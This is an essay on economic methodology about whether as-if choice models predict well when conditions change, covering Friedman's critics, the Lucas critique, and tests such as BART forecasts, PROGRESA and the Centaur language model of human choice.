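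Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, treats a preference as a disposition to choose in a certain way, given certain beliefs, and rejects both the behavioural and the mental reading. Many different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. The mechanism is mainly psychological in a person but not in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot. On this view, the driver may be disposed to turn right as long as he believes fuel is cheaper there. Saying so is informative even if we don't know the mechanism, because it implies that his choice would change if his belief did. Moscati also rejects both readings, in favour of what he calls "as-if mentalism". He would keep the mental vocabulary, because theorists need it to reason about such changes, but would not claim that it refers to anything in the driver's head.

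Part of this dispute is about evidence. To find out whether the driver's choice depends on his belief about prices, we can tell him that the left-hand station is now cheaper and see where he goes. Experiments can also show whether people's rankings are complete and stable enough to guide their choices, whether fielders predict where the ball will land, and whether people compare worst payoffs first.

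But Thoma and Hausman could agree about the results of every such experiment and still disagree about whether the driver has a preference, because they disagree about what a theory of choice is for. Thoma wants a theory that covers as many kinds of chooser as possible, and Hausman wants one that gives the chooser's reasons. Moscati's disagreement with those who say that only a true account of a mechanism explains anything is also about what a theory of choice is for.

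Gul and Pesendorfer's position combines a definition of economics with a claim about prediction. No experiment can refute the definition, which limits economics to choices. But if they also expect economists to lose little by ignoring everything else, whether they are right depends on how well models fitted to past choices predict new ones, and on how often evidence about the decision procedure would have improved those predictions.

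## Why a model that fits can fail when conditions change

An economist who ignores how people decide has to assume that whatever made her model fit the old data will also be present in the new case. Friedman's critics began to question this assumption in the early 1960s, first on logical grounds and later with examples from economic policy.

### What a successful test supports

In a discussion of Friedman's essay at the American Economic Association's 1962 meetings, Samuelson named its doctrine the "F-twist". He took it to mean that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, however unrealistic the theory or its assumptions are. Samuelson replied that Friedman was wrong to think factual inaccuracy "anything but a demerit for a theory" (quoted in Ben-Haim 2012, *Positivism, Axioms, and Responsible Decision Making*).

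*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) sets out Samuelson's argument, in which B is a theory, A is a compact list of its assumptions, and C is everything that follows from it. Since B follows from itself, C contains B. So A, B and C have the same content, and they are either all true or all false. If economists have confirmed only some of the consequences, C⁻, their evidence supports a weaker theory, B⁻, whose only consequences are C⁻. It does not support the rest of B.

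For the drivers at the junction, B is "minimises fuel cost". B implies that a driver turns right when the right-hand station is cheaper, and that he turns left when the left-hand one is. The first 100 days confirmed only the first of these, which is a weaker claim than B and implies nothing about day 101.

Taken strictly, this argument rules out too much. What happened on days 1 to 80 doesn't logically imply anything about days 81 to 100 either, and economists couldn't use a theory that covered only the cases they had already seen. Samuelson's logic shows that success in one part of a theory's range doesn't guarantee success in the rest, but we can't use it to tell which extrapolations are risky.

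Ben-Haim thinks Friedman was also partly right, and gives the law of inertia as an example. Under this law, a body keeps moving at a constant velocity unless a force acts on it. Nobody has ever observed a body doing this, and Aristotle's rule that moving bodies slow down unless something pushes them is closer to everyday experience, but it is far less useful. Samuelson could accept the example, because the law describes what happens without forces and is consistent with their existence. A physicist can add friction to the law and derive the slowing down, whereas an economist who adds habit to the claim that someone minimises fuel cost has to give up part of that claim.

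### Nearly true assumptions

Herbert Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, divided the theory of the firm into three claims:

- X: businessmen want to maximise profits.
- Y: they can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course of action.
- Z: prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise firms' profits.

On Simon's reading, Friedman thought a theory could falsely assume that managers want to maximise profits (X) and that they can and do work out how (Y), as long as prices and quantities were in fact at the levels that maximise firms' profits (Z). Simon replied that nobody had ever observed whether Z was true. To check, an economist would have to work out the best position for each firm, and she is no better at this than the firm is. For the same reason, he thought it didn't help to argue that only maximisers survive, since nobody can tell which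 firms are maximisers. But economists could observe how managers decide, and Simon thought the great weight of evidence was against Y. He wanted economists to replace X and Y with true statements about managers and build a new theory of markets on them.

Friedman has a reasonable answer to part of this, which is that an economist can check whether cigarette prices rise after a tax without knowing any manufacturer's best price. But this check tests only some implications of Z, and Simon's point still applies to the others.

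In place of Friedman's principle, Simon proposed that a model's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. Galileo could study motion in a vacuum because real conditions sometimes come close to one. Simon called unrealistic premises a "necessary evil" that scientists accept because they can only compute so much. He added that scientists need to know whether a departure from a model is larger than they can tolerate. Standard statistical tests do not measure this, and with enough data they will detect even a trivial departure.

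This principle lets the user of a model check something before a new case arises, but it does not hold for every model. If drivers can see every station's price for free, the stations undercut each other until prices are close to cost. Now suppose that checking another station takes each driver one cent's worth of time. If all stations charge the same, any of them can raise the price of a tank of fuel by half a cent without losing customers, since nobody will spend a cent's worth of time to save half a cent. The others can then do the same, and the increases can continue. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that prices in such a market can end up as high as a monopolist would set them. The assumption that checking is free was almost true, but the conclusion was badly wrong. We have to know how a conclusion depends on an assumption to judge whether the assumption is close enough to the truth.

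### What an unrealistic assumption may assert

Economists often assume that a country has no foreign trade, although they know it has some. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that a sentence like this can make three different claims, which Friedman had failed to distinguish. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, works through them for the case of trade:

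- Negligibility: trade has too little effect on the thing we are predicting to matter.
- Domain: the model applies only to countries that have no trade, or so little that it makes no difference.
- Heuristic: we leave trade out for now to keep the reasoning simple, and will include it later.

The negligibility claim can be true even though the country does trade. Mäki thinks it is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade, and more likely to be true for a rough forecast than for a precise one. Musgrave argued that Friedman was wrong to think that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions, for all three kinds of assumption.

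The distinction affects how someone should use a model in a new case. If an economist has claimed that trade is negligible, she should ask whether it still is. If she has limited the model to countries without trade, she should ask whether the new country is one of them, and not use the model if it isn't. If she has only left trade for a later model, this one may not be ready for use. Mäki points out that nobody can confirm a promise to drop an assumption until the later model exists, and that keeping the promise does little to justify the earlier model.

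Musgrave suspected that under criticism a negligibility assumption turns into a domain assumption, and then into a merely heuristic one, without anybody noticing. At the junction, an economist might assume that drivers minimise fuel cost, meaning that habit makes no noticeable difference to where they buy fuel. Then the prices swap, and most of the town keeps turning right. She answers that her model was only about drivers who compare prices. When a station owner asks how many of his customers do that, she calls the model a useful first step. She still says that drivers minimise fuel cost, but she no longer claims anything that could help the owner set his price.

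### The mechanic's opinion

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, an essay of 1992, Hausman grants Friedman his aim for the sake of argument. He supposes that economists want correct predictions about one class of phenomena and nothing else. He then reconstructs Friedman's reasoning as follows:

1. A good hypothesis gives correct and informative predictions about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain.
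2. Therefore, the only test of a hypothesis is whether it gives such predictions.
3. Therefore, nothing else about it matters to its scientific assessment, including whether its assumptions are realistic.

Hausman argues that the same reasoning could lead someone to buy a bad used car. The buyer would say that a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test of a used car is whether it drives this way, and nothing a mechanic finds under the hood matters.

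The second step doesn't follow from the first. The first step describes how a good car performs over its whole future, but a test drive shows only a small sample of that performance. If the buyer could easily test everything the car would ever do, he would learn nothing more from a mechanic. Because he can't, the state of the engine gives him evidence about how the car will perform beyond the test drive. Hausman thinks the mechanic is especially useful when the buyer plans to use the car in new circumstances, or when it has broken down.

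A false assumption may hardly matter where a model is used, just as a broken air conditioner hardly matters in Alaska. For example, the assumption that goods are infinitely divisible is false but does little harm in a market for grain. Hausman also accepts that inspecting a model's assumptions is less important when it has a long record of success, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. But that record is little evidence about how the model will do in very different conditions, just as seven years on flat city streets are little evidence about how the car's brakes will work on a mountain pass.

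Friedman's best reply is that the mechanic's knowledge also comes from predictions. A mechanic knows that a worn belt matters because cars with worn belts have broken down. In a passage that Mäki quotes, Friedman wrote that only a theory's predictions can settle whether it is realistic enough. Mäki himself thinks nobody can test an assumption directly. To find out whether managers maximise profits, an economist has to work out what profit-maximising managers would do or say, and compare this with what she observes. On this view, looking under the hood means testing predictions about another class of phenomena. Economists then learn a theory's range of validity, which Friedman considered part of the theory, by finding out where its predictions fail.

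A government considering a new tax has to judge beforehand whether the model will work, so it needs some idea of why the model worked before. Friedman partly conceded this when he wrote that people may have to judge a hypothesis before any satisfactory test is possible, using whatever inadequate evidence they have. According to Hausman, who cites the historian Daniel Hammond, this passage echoes criticisms that George Stigler and Arthur Burns had made of an earlier draft.

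### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a curve relating British unemployment to wage growth. Two years later, Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a version for the United States that related unemployment to price inflation. They described it in the caption as a "menu of choice", and many economists came to believe that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In 1968 Friedman argued that this would work only for a while. When prices rise faster than people expect, the wages workers have accepted are worth less than they thought. Labour is therefore cheaper, so employers hire more people. Once workers notice, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level.

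A simple formula captures the argument. Let *u* be the unemployment rate, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect, all in per cent. Suppose that

*u* = *u*\* − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where *u*\* is the unemployment rate when people's expectations are correct, say 6%. An economist has data from years in which inflation varied a little but people always expected it to be zero. In those years *u* was 6 − 0.5π, so she fits this line and it matches her data perfectly. According to the line, inflation of 5% cuts unemployment by 2.5 points, to 3.5%. The government tries it.

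| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment according to the line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical old year | 1% | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| First year of the policy | 5% | 0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Once people expect 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 6% |
| First year back at zero | 0% | 5% | 6% | 8.5% |

The line passes its first test under the new policy, then fails. The policy now cuts unemployment by nothing, and the government cannot give it up without a year of higher unemployment. More data from the old years would not have warned the economist, since expected inflation never varied in them. Any line of the form

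*u* = 6 − 0.5π + *b*πᵉ

fits those years equally well, whatever *b* is. If *b* is zero, the gain from inflation lasts for ever, and if *b* is 0.5 it disappears. Economists say that data identify a quantity when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one value of it possible. The old data do not identify *b*, so the economist needs some other reason to believe one value rather than another.

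Friedman found his reason by thinking about what workers and employers know and want. Picchio argues in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* that a defender of the Phillips curve could have turned the 1953 essay against him. The curve was meant to predict unemployment and inflation, and it had done so. On this view, it was irrelevant that workers' expectations would adjust, because what workers believe belongs to a different class of phenomena. Friedman could have waited for the data to prove him right, but he thought the initial effects of higher inflation would take two to five years to wear off, and governments needed advice in the meantime.

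Picchio's imaginary opponent is stricter than Friedman's essay, which allows indirect evidence from related phenomena. But Friedman's warning relied on the kind of reasoning about people's thoughts that he had told Lester's readers to set aside. Unemployment and inflation rose together in the recession of 1973 to 1975, as Friedman's argument implied they could. Picchio quotes Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, who call his warning one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist. Picchio also notes that the historian James Forder disputes the usual story of how firmly economists had believed in the curve.

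Robert Lucas generalised the problem in 1976. *Lucas Critique*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out his notation. An economist describes the economy by a list of variables *y*, which depend on their previous values, on outside influences *x* such as policy, and on random shocks ε:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ).

An economist estimates a model's parameters θ from past data, then changes the policy variable *x* to predict what a new policy would do. This works only if θ stays the same. But θ partly reflects how people respond to policy, and they respond differently once they understand that the policy has changed.

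The slope of the Phillips curve is such a number. Suppose that people can foresee a fraction *k* of each year's inflation, so that πᵉ = *k*π. Then *u* = *u*\* − 0.5(1 − *k*)π, and a fitted line will have a slope of −0.5(1 − *k*). If the central bank always takes people by surprise, *k* is 0 and the slope is −0.5. If it announces its plans and keeps to them, *k* is 1 and the slope is 0. Each slope is correct, but only under the policy that produced it.

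*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (Uneasy Money, 2013) describes two other examples that Lucas gave, one about consumer spending and one about tax credits for investment. People who expect a tax cut to last will spend more of it than people who expect it to end next year. Firms may instead respond more to a temporary tax credit, hurrying to buy machines before it expires. In both cases, the response depends on how long people think the policy will last, so data from a temporary policy can mislead a government considering a lasting one, and vice versa.

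In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts. A forecaster who expects no change of policy can keep using the fitted line, like the owner of the right-hand station ordering next week's fuel. But Lucas considered the existing models invalid for comparing policies, "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". He was raising the same objection to the forecasting models governments were using that Hausman raises to relying on a test drive.

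### Maximisers as the cure

Economists found that fitted relationships could break down when policy changed. Some concluded that they should study how people really form expectations and decide. But in the most influential response, Lucas and many others built models in which people maximise a utility function over their whole future, usually with expectations that are correct on average. These are as-if models, because hardly anyone thinks that households solve such problems.

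The reasoning behind this depends on invariant parameters, quantities in a model that keep their values when the policy or the environment changes. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the idea to the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago between 1939 and 1955. Later economists looked for invariant parameters in people's tastes and in technology. They argued that a worker's willingness to give up an hour of leisure for a given amount of goods, for example, doesn't depend on who runs the central bank. In structural econometrics, economists estimate tastes from behaviour under the old policy and use them to predict how people would respond to a new one, before anyone has observed that response.

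The maximising model has an advantage over the fitted line because it includes expectations, so it can be used to predict the effect of a change in them. But the prediction is correct only if tastes and technology stay the same and people adjust as the model assumes. Including a maximiser in the model doesn't guarantee either condition.

Even the 0.5 in the formula may depend on policy. In 1973 Lucas compared 18 countries and found that extra spending raised output much less in Argentina and Paraguay, where prices were volatile, than in countries with steadier prices. He argued that producers used to inflation are less likely to mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. A government that made inflation more erratic could therefore change the 0.5 as well as people's expectations.

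Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers consider their own models immune to his critique. Those models assume that people correctly anticipate future prices and that everyone's plans are compatible. An unfamiliar policy is likely to make both assumptions less accurate, at least at first. Picchio makes a related criticism of models that represent a whole economy as a single maximiser who knows in detail how a proposed policy will work, and suggests that such models may be a step backward overall.

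Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and he described the record of the structural approach as "at best, mixed". Some economists went back to describing the data as accurately as possible, with less theory. Others looked for natural experiments, events that change one influence on behaviour almost as a randomised trial would. Heckman writes that this second group measures the effects of existing policies and regards predicting the effects of untried ones as impossible. Ben-Haim would predict this shortage of stable parameters. People act on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so he expects the laws of an economy to keep changing.

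A rule of thumb can stay fixed when conditions change, as a taste can. The bakery that always adds 50% to its costs kept that markup when the supermarket closed, although a maximiser would have raised it. But the habit of expecting no inflation, on which the Phillips curve depended, did not last. Nobody can tell from a model's form which of its quantities will stay fixed when conditions change. The objection that began with Samuelson therefore counts against any model that treats something as fixed without evidence that it is, whether the model contains a maximiser or a rule of thumb.

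### How much has to stay the same

Jacob Marschak, who had directed the Cowles Commission, argued in a 1953 essay that what an economist needs to know about a decision to predict how it will change depends on the policy question. For many questions, she can make the prediction from certain combinations of a full model's parameters, without knowing each parameter separately. Heckman later called this Marschak's maxim.

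In the Phillips curve example, someone who expects no change in policy needs only the fitted line. The line is also enough for a government planning a single year of surprise inflation, provided that people still expect no inflation. A government that wants 5% inflation permanently needs to know the combined effect of inflation and expected inflation, which is *b* − 0.5 for each point. It doesn't need to know *b* and the 0.5 separately, or the tastes of workers. If its economists could find a similar country that had lived with steady inflation at several different rates, they could get the combined effect directly from the unemployment figures for those periods.

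The maxim even lets an economist predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Suppose a town has never taxed bread, but its bakeries have often changed their prices. If buyers care only about the total they pay, a tax that adds 20 cents to the price of a loaf will reduce sales as much as a 20-cent price rise did. The economist can predict this without a utility function, but only if buyers respond to the tax as they do to the price. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found in 2009 that American shoppers respond less to a sales tax when the shelf label doesn't include it.

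When people make a series of choices over time, their choices generally do not identify the payoffs behind them. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) showed in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* how to tell which predictions are nevertheless the same for every set of payoffs that fits the data.

Imagine people who decide each year whether to run a market stall. An economist knows that they value money a year from now at 90% of money today, and sees when they open and close. Their circumstances also vary from year to year for reasons she can't see, so they don't all make the same choice. Two accounts of their average payoffs, in thousands of dollars, imply exactly the same behaviour:

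| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening | 20 | 30 |
| Profit in each year open | 2 | 3 |
| Resale value on closing | 5 | 15 |

On the second account, an owner pays 10 more to open, earns 1 more each year and gets 10 more back at the end. If he closes after one year, the extra income is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 when he opens. If he closes after two, it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. The extra income always equals the extra cost, so it doesn't affect whether he opens. For someone who already has a stall, the extra income is worth 10 whether he closes now or later, so it doesn't affect when he closes either.

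Suppose the town offers a grant of 5 to anyone who opens a stall. The cost of opening falls to 15 on the first account and 25 on the second. The difference between the two costs is still 10, and both accounts imply the same number of new stalls, so the economist can predict the effect of the grant without knowing which account is right. But if the town instead pays half the cost of opening, the cost falls to 10 on the first account and 15 on the second. The difference shrinks to 5, and the second account implies more new stalls than the first. No amount of data on past openings and closings can settle which prediction is correct, but a few receipts for second-hand stalls might.

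Friedman noted in 1953 that data can single out one hypothesis only within a class the economist has chosen beforehand. In this example, every hypothesis in the class assumes that people maximise the discounted value of their payoffs and that the grant leaves their other payoffs unchanged. If people open stalls because their neighbours do, both accounts may predict the effect of the grant equally badly. The economist could learn more by having the town offer the grant in a few streets first.

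## Tests of prediction on human choices

Towns rarely try out a policy on a few streets before adopting it, so economists seldom learn how good their forecasts were. But researchers have sometimes fitted a model of choice in one setting and compared its predictions with what people did in another. What we can conclude from such a test depends on how different the second setting was, which rival forecast the model was compared with, and whether the researchers used any information about how people decide.

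### A railway nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was under construction around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use it. As he recalls in Access Magazine, his team surveyed people in 1972 and a larger sample in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

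The team could not look up how much commuters liked a train they had never taken. Instead they described each way of getting to work by its cost, its travel time and similar features. They used people's existing choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, and added up the weighted features of option *i* to get its utility *V*ᵢ. Commuters are also influenced by things that researchers don't see. Under a standard assumption about these influences, a commuter picks option *i* with probability

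exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ).

Suppose we model commuters as if they maximise utility, and exp(*V*) is 4 for driving and 1 for the bus, so that 80% of them drive. The model predicts that a new train whose fares and times give it an exp(*V*) of 0.35 will attract 0.35/(4 + 1 + 0.35), or about 6.5%, of commuters.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. In his Nobel lecture he gave the full comparison for 631 commuters:

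| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck. The 6.2% who took BART were only 39 people, and chance alone could easily have made that 33 or 45. The model's figure for driving alone was four percentage points too low. The model was also much better at predicting the group's choices than individuals' choices. It assigned the 39 people who took BART an average probability of only 29% of doing so.

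The formula also implies that a new train takes passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares. If a train is more like a bus than a car, bus passengers will switch more readily than drivers. The errors in the table are consistent with this. The formula predicted too many people on the bus and too few driving alone, although other mistakes could produce the same pattern.

The official forecast was a weak standard of comparison. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study in which Don Pickrell compared forecasts with actual ridership for ten federally funded American rail projects. The forecasts were too high by 65% on average. Someone who had known this could have corrected the official BART forecast from 15% to about 9%, much closer to the actual 6.2% but still well above it. The new railway also changed conditions less than it might seem to have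 done, because commuters had already been trading time against money for years.

### A subsidy nobody had received

In the late 1990s, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school. The government started in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could measure the effect of the payments by comparing these villages with the others. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) tried to predict that effect without using any data from after the payments began. They modelled parents who decide over the years whether to have more children and whether to send each child to school. According to an earlier version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, they fitted the model to families who were not receiving a subsidy, namely those in the comparison villages and those in the other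 villages before the programme began.

Researchers can predict how families would respond to a school grant by studying families without one, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages differ from village to village. Imagine a family with 1,000 pesos a month whose child could earn 400. With a grant of 150 for attendance, the family has 1,150 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,400 if the child works. Another family with 1,150 pesos, no grant, and a child who could earn 250 has the same two options. If the families are otherwise alike, the second family's choice shows what the first would do with the grant.

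Todd and Wolpin report that the programme's predicted effects tracked the experimental results. Structural econometricians had hoped to make forecasts of this kind. The experiment is also a cleaner test than BART, because the comparison villages show what would have happened without the payments. But the model was not tested against a rival forecast based only on the effects of past subsidies, because there were no data from which to make one.

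The prediction depends on parents treating a peso of grant like a peso of wages, which they might not do if, for instance, they regard the grant as money meant for the child. Other economists who studied the same experiment allowed the grant and wages to have different effects, but to do so they needed data from villages where families already received the grant. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to find a different payment schedule that would raise average schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment supports this forecast only indirectly, since no village received payments on that schedule.

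### Utility models against learning algorithms

One railway and one subsidy are too few to show how often such forecasts succeed. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared models across many pairs of settings, using data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers in experimental economics. Each participant had stated a certainty equivalent for gambles with two possible prizes, meaning the guaranteed sum she considered just as good as the gamble.

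The researchers fitted expected utility theory, cumulative prospect theory and two machine-learning methods to these answers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the gambles into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one answer for each group. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a gamble mostly from the answers to similar gambles.

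When the algorithms and economic models were trained and tested on the same group of participants, each algorithm had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62, and for the random forest, between 1.02 and 6.42. The forest often predicted new groups well, but its largest errors were much larger than prospect theory's.

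The algorithms did worse when the gambles changed than when only the people did. Thirty of the groups came from a single study of 30 countries, in which nearly all participants had valued the same 27 gambles. Among these groups, the algorithms' errors were about as large as those of the economic models. Andrews and colleagues give an example to show why new gambles were harder for the algorithms. People in one group value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A utility function that raises each prize to the power of 0.58 fits this answer, and so does a decision tree that always predicts $3. A second group faces a gamble with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and values it at $11. The utility function predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

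In three of the groups, the two prizes were the same in every gamble and only the probabilities varied. The researchers fitted a simple rule to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's. The predicted ratio was 5.47 after training on one of these three groups and 1.43 otherwise. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap between the algorithms and the economic models.

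This is good evidence for the as-if models, but the knowledge that helped them is quite basic. A gamble that pays at least $10 is worth at least $10 to almost anybody. The utility models assume this, but a random forest has to learn it from suitable examples. Neither economic model describes how participants arrived at their answers, so the study doesn't show whether adding that would have helped.

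The forecast ranges in the study also assume that the new setting comes from the same population of settings as the old ones. When the researchers relax this assumption, prospect theory keeps its advantage in the worst cases. But they name McFadden's forecast as one where the assumption is unlikely to hold for the periods before and after the change. They would need data from before and after a change in many cases to find out how reliable such forecasts are.

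### Footballers in the laboratory

In a penalty kick, a predictable player is at a disadvantage. Suppose a kicker scores 60% of the time if he and the goalkeeper both go left, and 70% if both go right. He scores 95% of the time if he shoots left and the goalkeeper dives right, and 90% if he shoots right and the goalkeeper dives left. If he shoots left 36% of the time, he scores about 79% of his penalties whichever way the goalkeeper dives. With any other mixture, the goalkeeper can lower this figure by choosing the right direction to dive. The kicker's choices must also follow no pattern, or the goalkeeper could guess the next one. Game theorists call this minimax play. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported that 1,417 penalties from professional matches fitted both requirements.

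In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij then had professional players play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals came very close to minimax play, with payoffs near the theoretical ones and no detectable pattern from one choice to the next, but college students did not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found the same difference in a second game, new to both groups, and concluded that the players had brought their skill from the field.

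Levitt, List and Reiley disputed this in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010). They ran laboratory experiments with students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional footballers, and found that none of the four groups generally played close to minimax.

Wooders (2010) reanalysed the original data in *Does Experience Teach?* and found that professionals who chose an action unusually often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it unusually rarely in the second. A player who compensates like this can end up with almost exactly the right proportion overall, but an opponent who keeps count can exploit this. On this and other measures, the students were closer to minimax play than the professionals were.

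We can't work out from the game's payoffs whether a footballer who mixes his shots well on the pitch will also mix his choices well at a table in the laboratory. That may depend on how he mixes his shots. If he relies on small things that vary from one penalty to the next, such as how the ball sits or how the goalkeeper stands, his shots can look random even if he has no general ability to randomise. Those cues are missing in the laboratory. The same question arises for Friedman's billiard player, but with footballers, researchers did test the experts in a new setting, and they disagreed about how well the experts played.

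### What response times add

None of the studies so far gave a model information about the decision process and checked whether its forecasts improved. Researchers have done this with response times. Many of them use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options builds up evidence for one over the other until the total reaches a threshold. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate *v*, called the drift, but noise pushes it back and forth. If the thresholds are at *a* and −*a*, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the person chooses the better option with probability

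1/(1 + exp(−2*av*))

and takes (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*) seconds on average.

The first formula contains *a* and *v* only as a product. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone sees a clear difference and decides hastily or sees a faint difference and decides carefully, but can tell from how long the person takes to decide.

| | Quick shopper | Careful shopper |
|---|---|---|
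| Drift | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Threshold | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses the better product | 73% | 73% |
| Average time | 0.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Chooses the better product when a deadline lowers the threshold to 0.5 | 62% | 56% |

A model fitted only to the two shoppers' choices treats them as identical, so it cannot predict that the deadline will hurt the careful one more.

Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the drift-diffusion model with the logistic model that economists normally use for such choices, McFadden's formula for two options. In both of his experiments, the drift-diffusion model with response times predicted choices in a new but related environment better than the logistic model did. It also predicted how long people would take to choose, which the logistic model does not predict.

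Clithero both added response times to the data and used a model of the process to interpret them, so his comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, also used response times, but without assuming any particular utility function. Their method predicted better than standard utility estimates in two sets of choices between gambles. So response times can be useful even without the drift-diffusion model.

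*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a series of consumer experiments which suggest that process data may help more when predictions go further beyond the original data. The drift-diffusion model predicted better than a logistic model that used only choices, and its advantage was larger for new consumers than for further choices by the same ones. It also predicted better in new choice environments. Unlike the mouse-tracking studies of heuristics, these experiments used process data to forecast choices, a use Gul and Pesendorfer could accept. But the changes in conditions were small compared with a new railway or a new subsidy, and the rival models used less data.

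### Centaur and its critics

The opposite approach is to collect a huge number of choices and do without any theory of how people make them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this with a language model they call Centaur. They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, including each participant's instructions, choices and results, for a total of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

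They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the participant did, so a lower score is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 to one of 57%. For comparison, they used 14 cognitive and statistical models that researchers had developed for particular kinds of task, including prospect theory and several models of learning from reward.

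| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the second test, participants travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The third test was a gambling game with three options, while the specialised model came from a game with two. Random guessing among the three options would score 1.10, so the specialised model did little better than guessing.

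This seems to contradict the results on certainty equivalents, where the models with more structure transferred better, but the training data differed. A random forest trained on one group of participants had data on very few kinds of gamble, while Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, some of them with more than three options. In the earlier study, the gap also narrowed somewhat when the algorithms were trained on three groups. A method without a theory can transfer well if its training data cover the relevant variety, so its success on a new case depends on how far outside that variety the case lies.

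The comparison may also have been unfair to the specialised models. Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants, but Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers typically fit such models to each participant separately. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions to that person's habits.

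Predicting the next choice from the previous ones is often easy. At the junction, someone who predicts that a driver will go to the same station as yesterday makes one mistake when the prices swap, and is right again the day after. But nothing in this rule would make a driver change stations, so if we used it alone to generate a driver's whole record, the record would show a right turn every day.

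Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play whole experiments by itself, with its own choices fed back as input. In one game, the option that paid more often became the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few disappointing trials. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. The untrained Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting the next choice in this game, but behaved more like a learner when it played by itself.

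The two teams disagree about a second game, in which people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar average score, 54.1 points against 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices ahead. They also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, participants use feedback to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. A specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people's responses and at producing similar ones.

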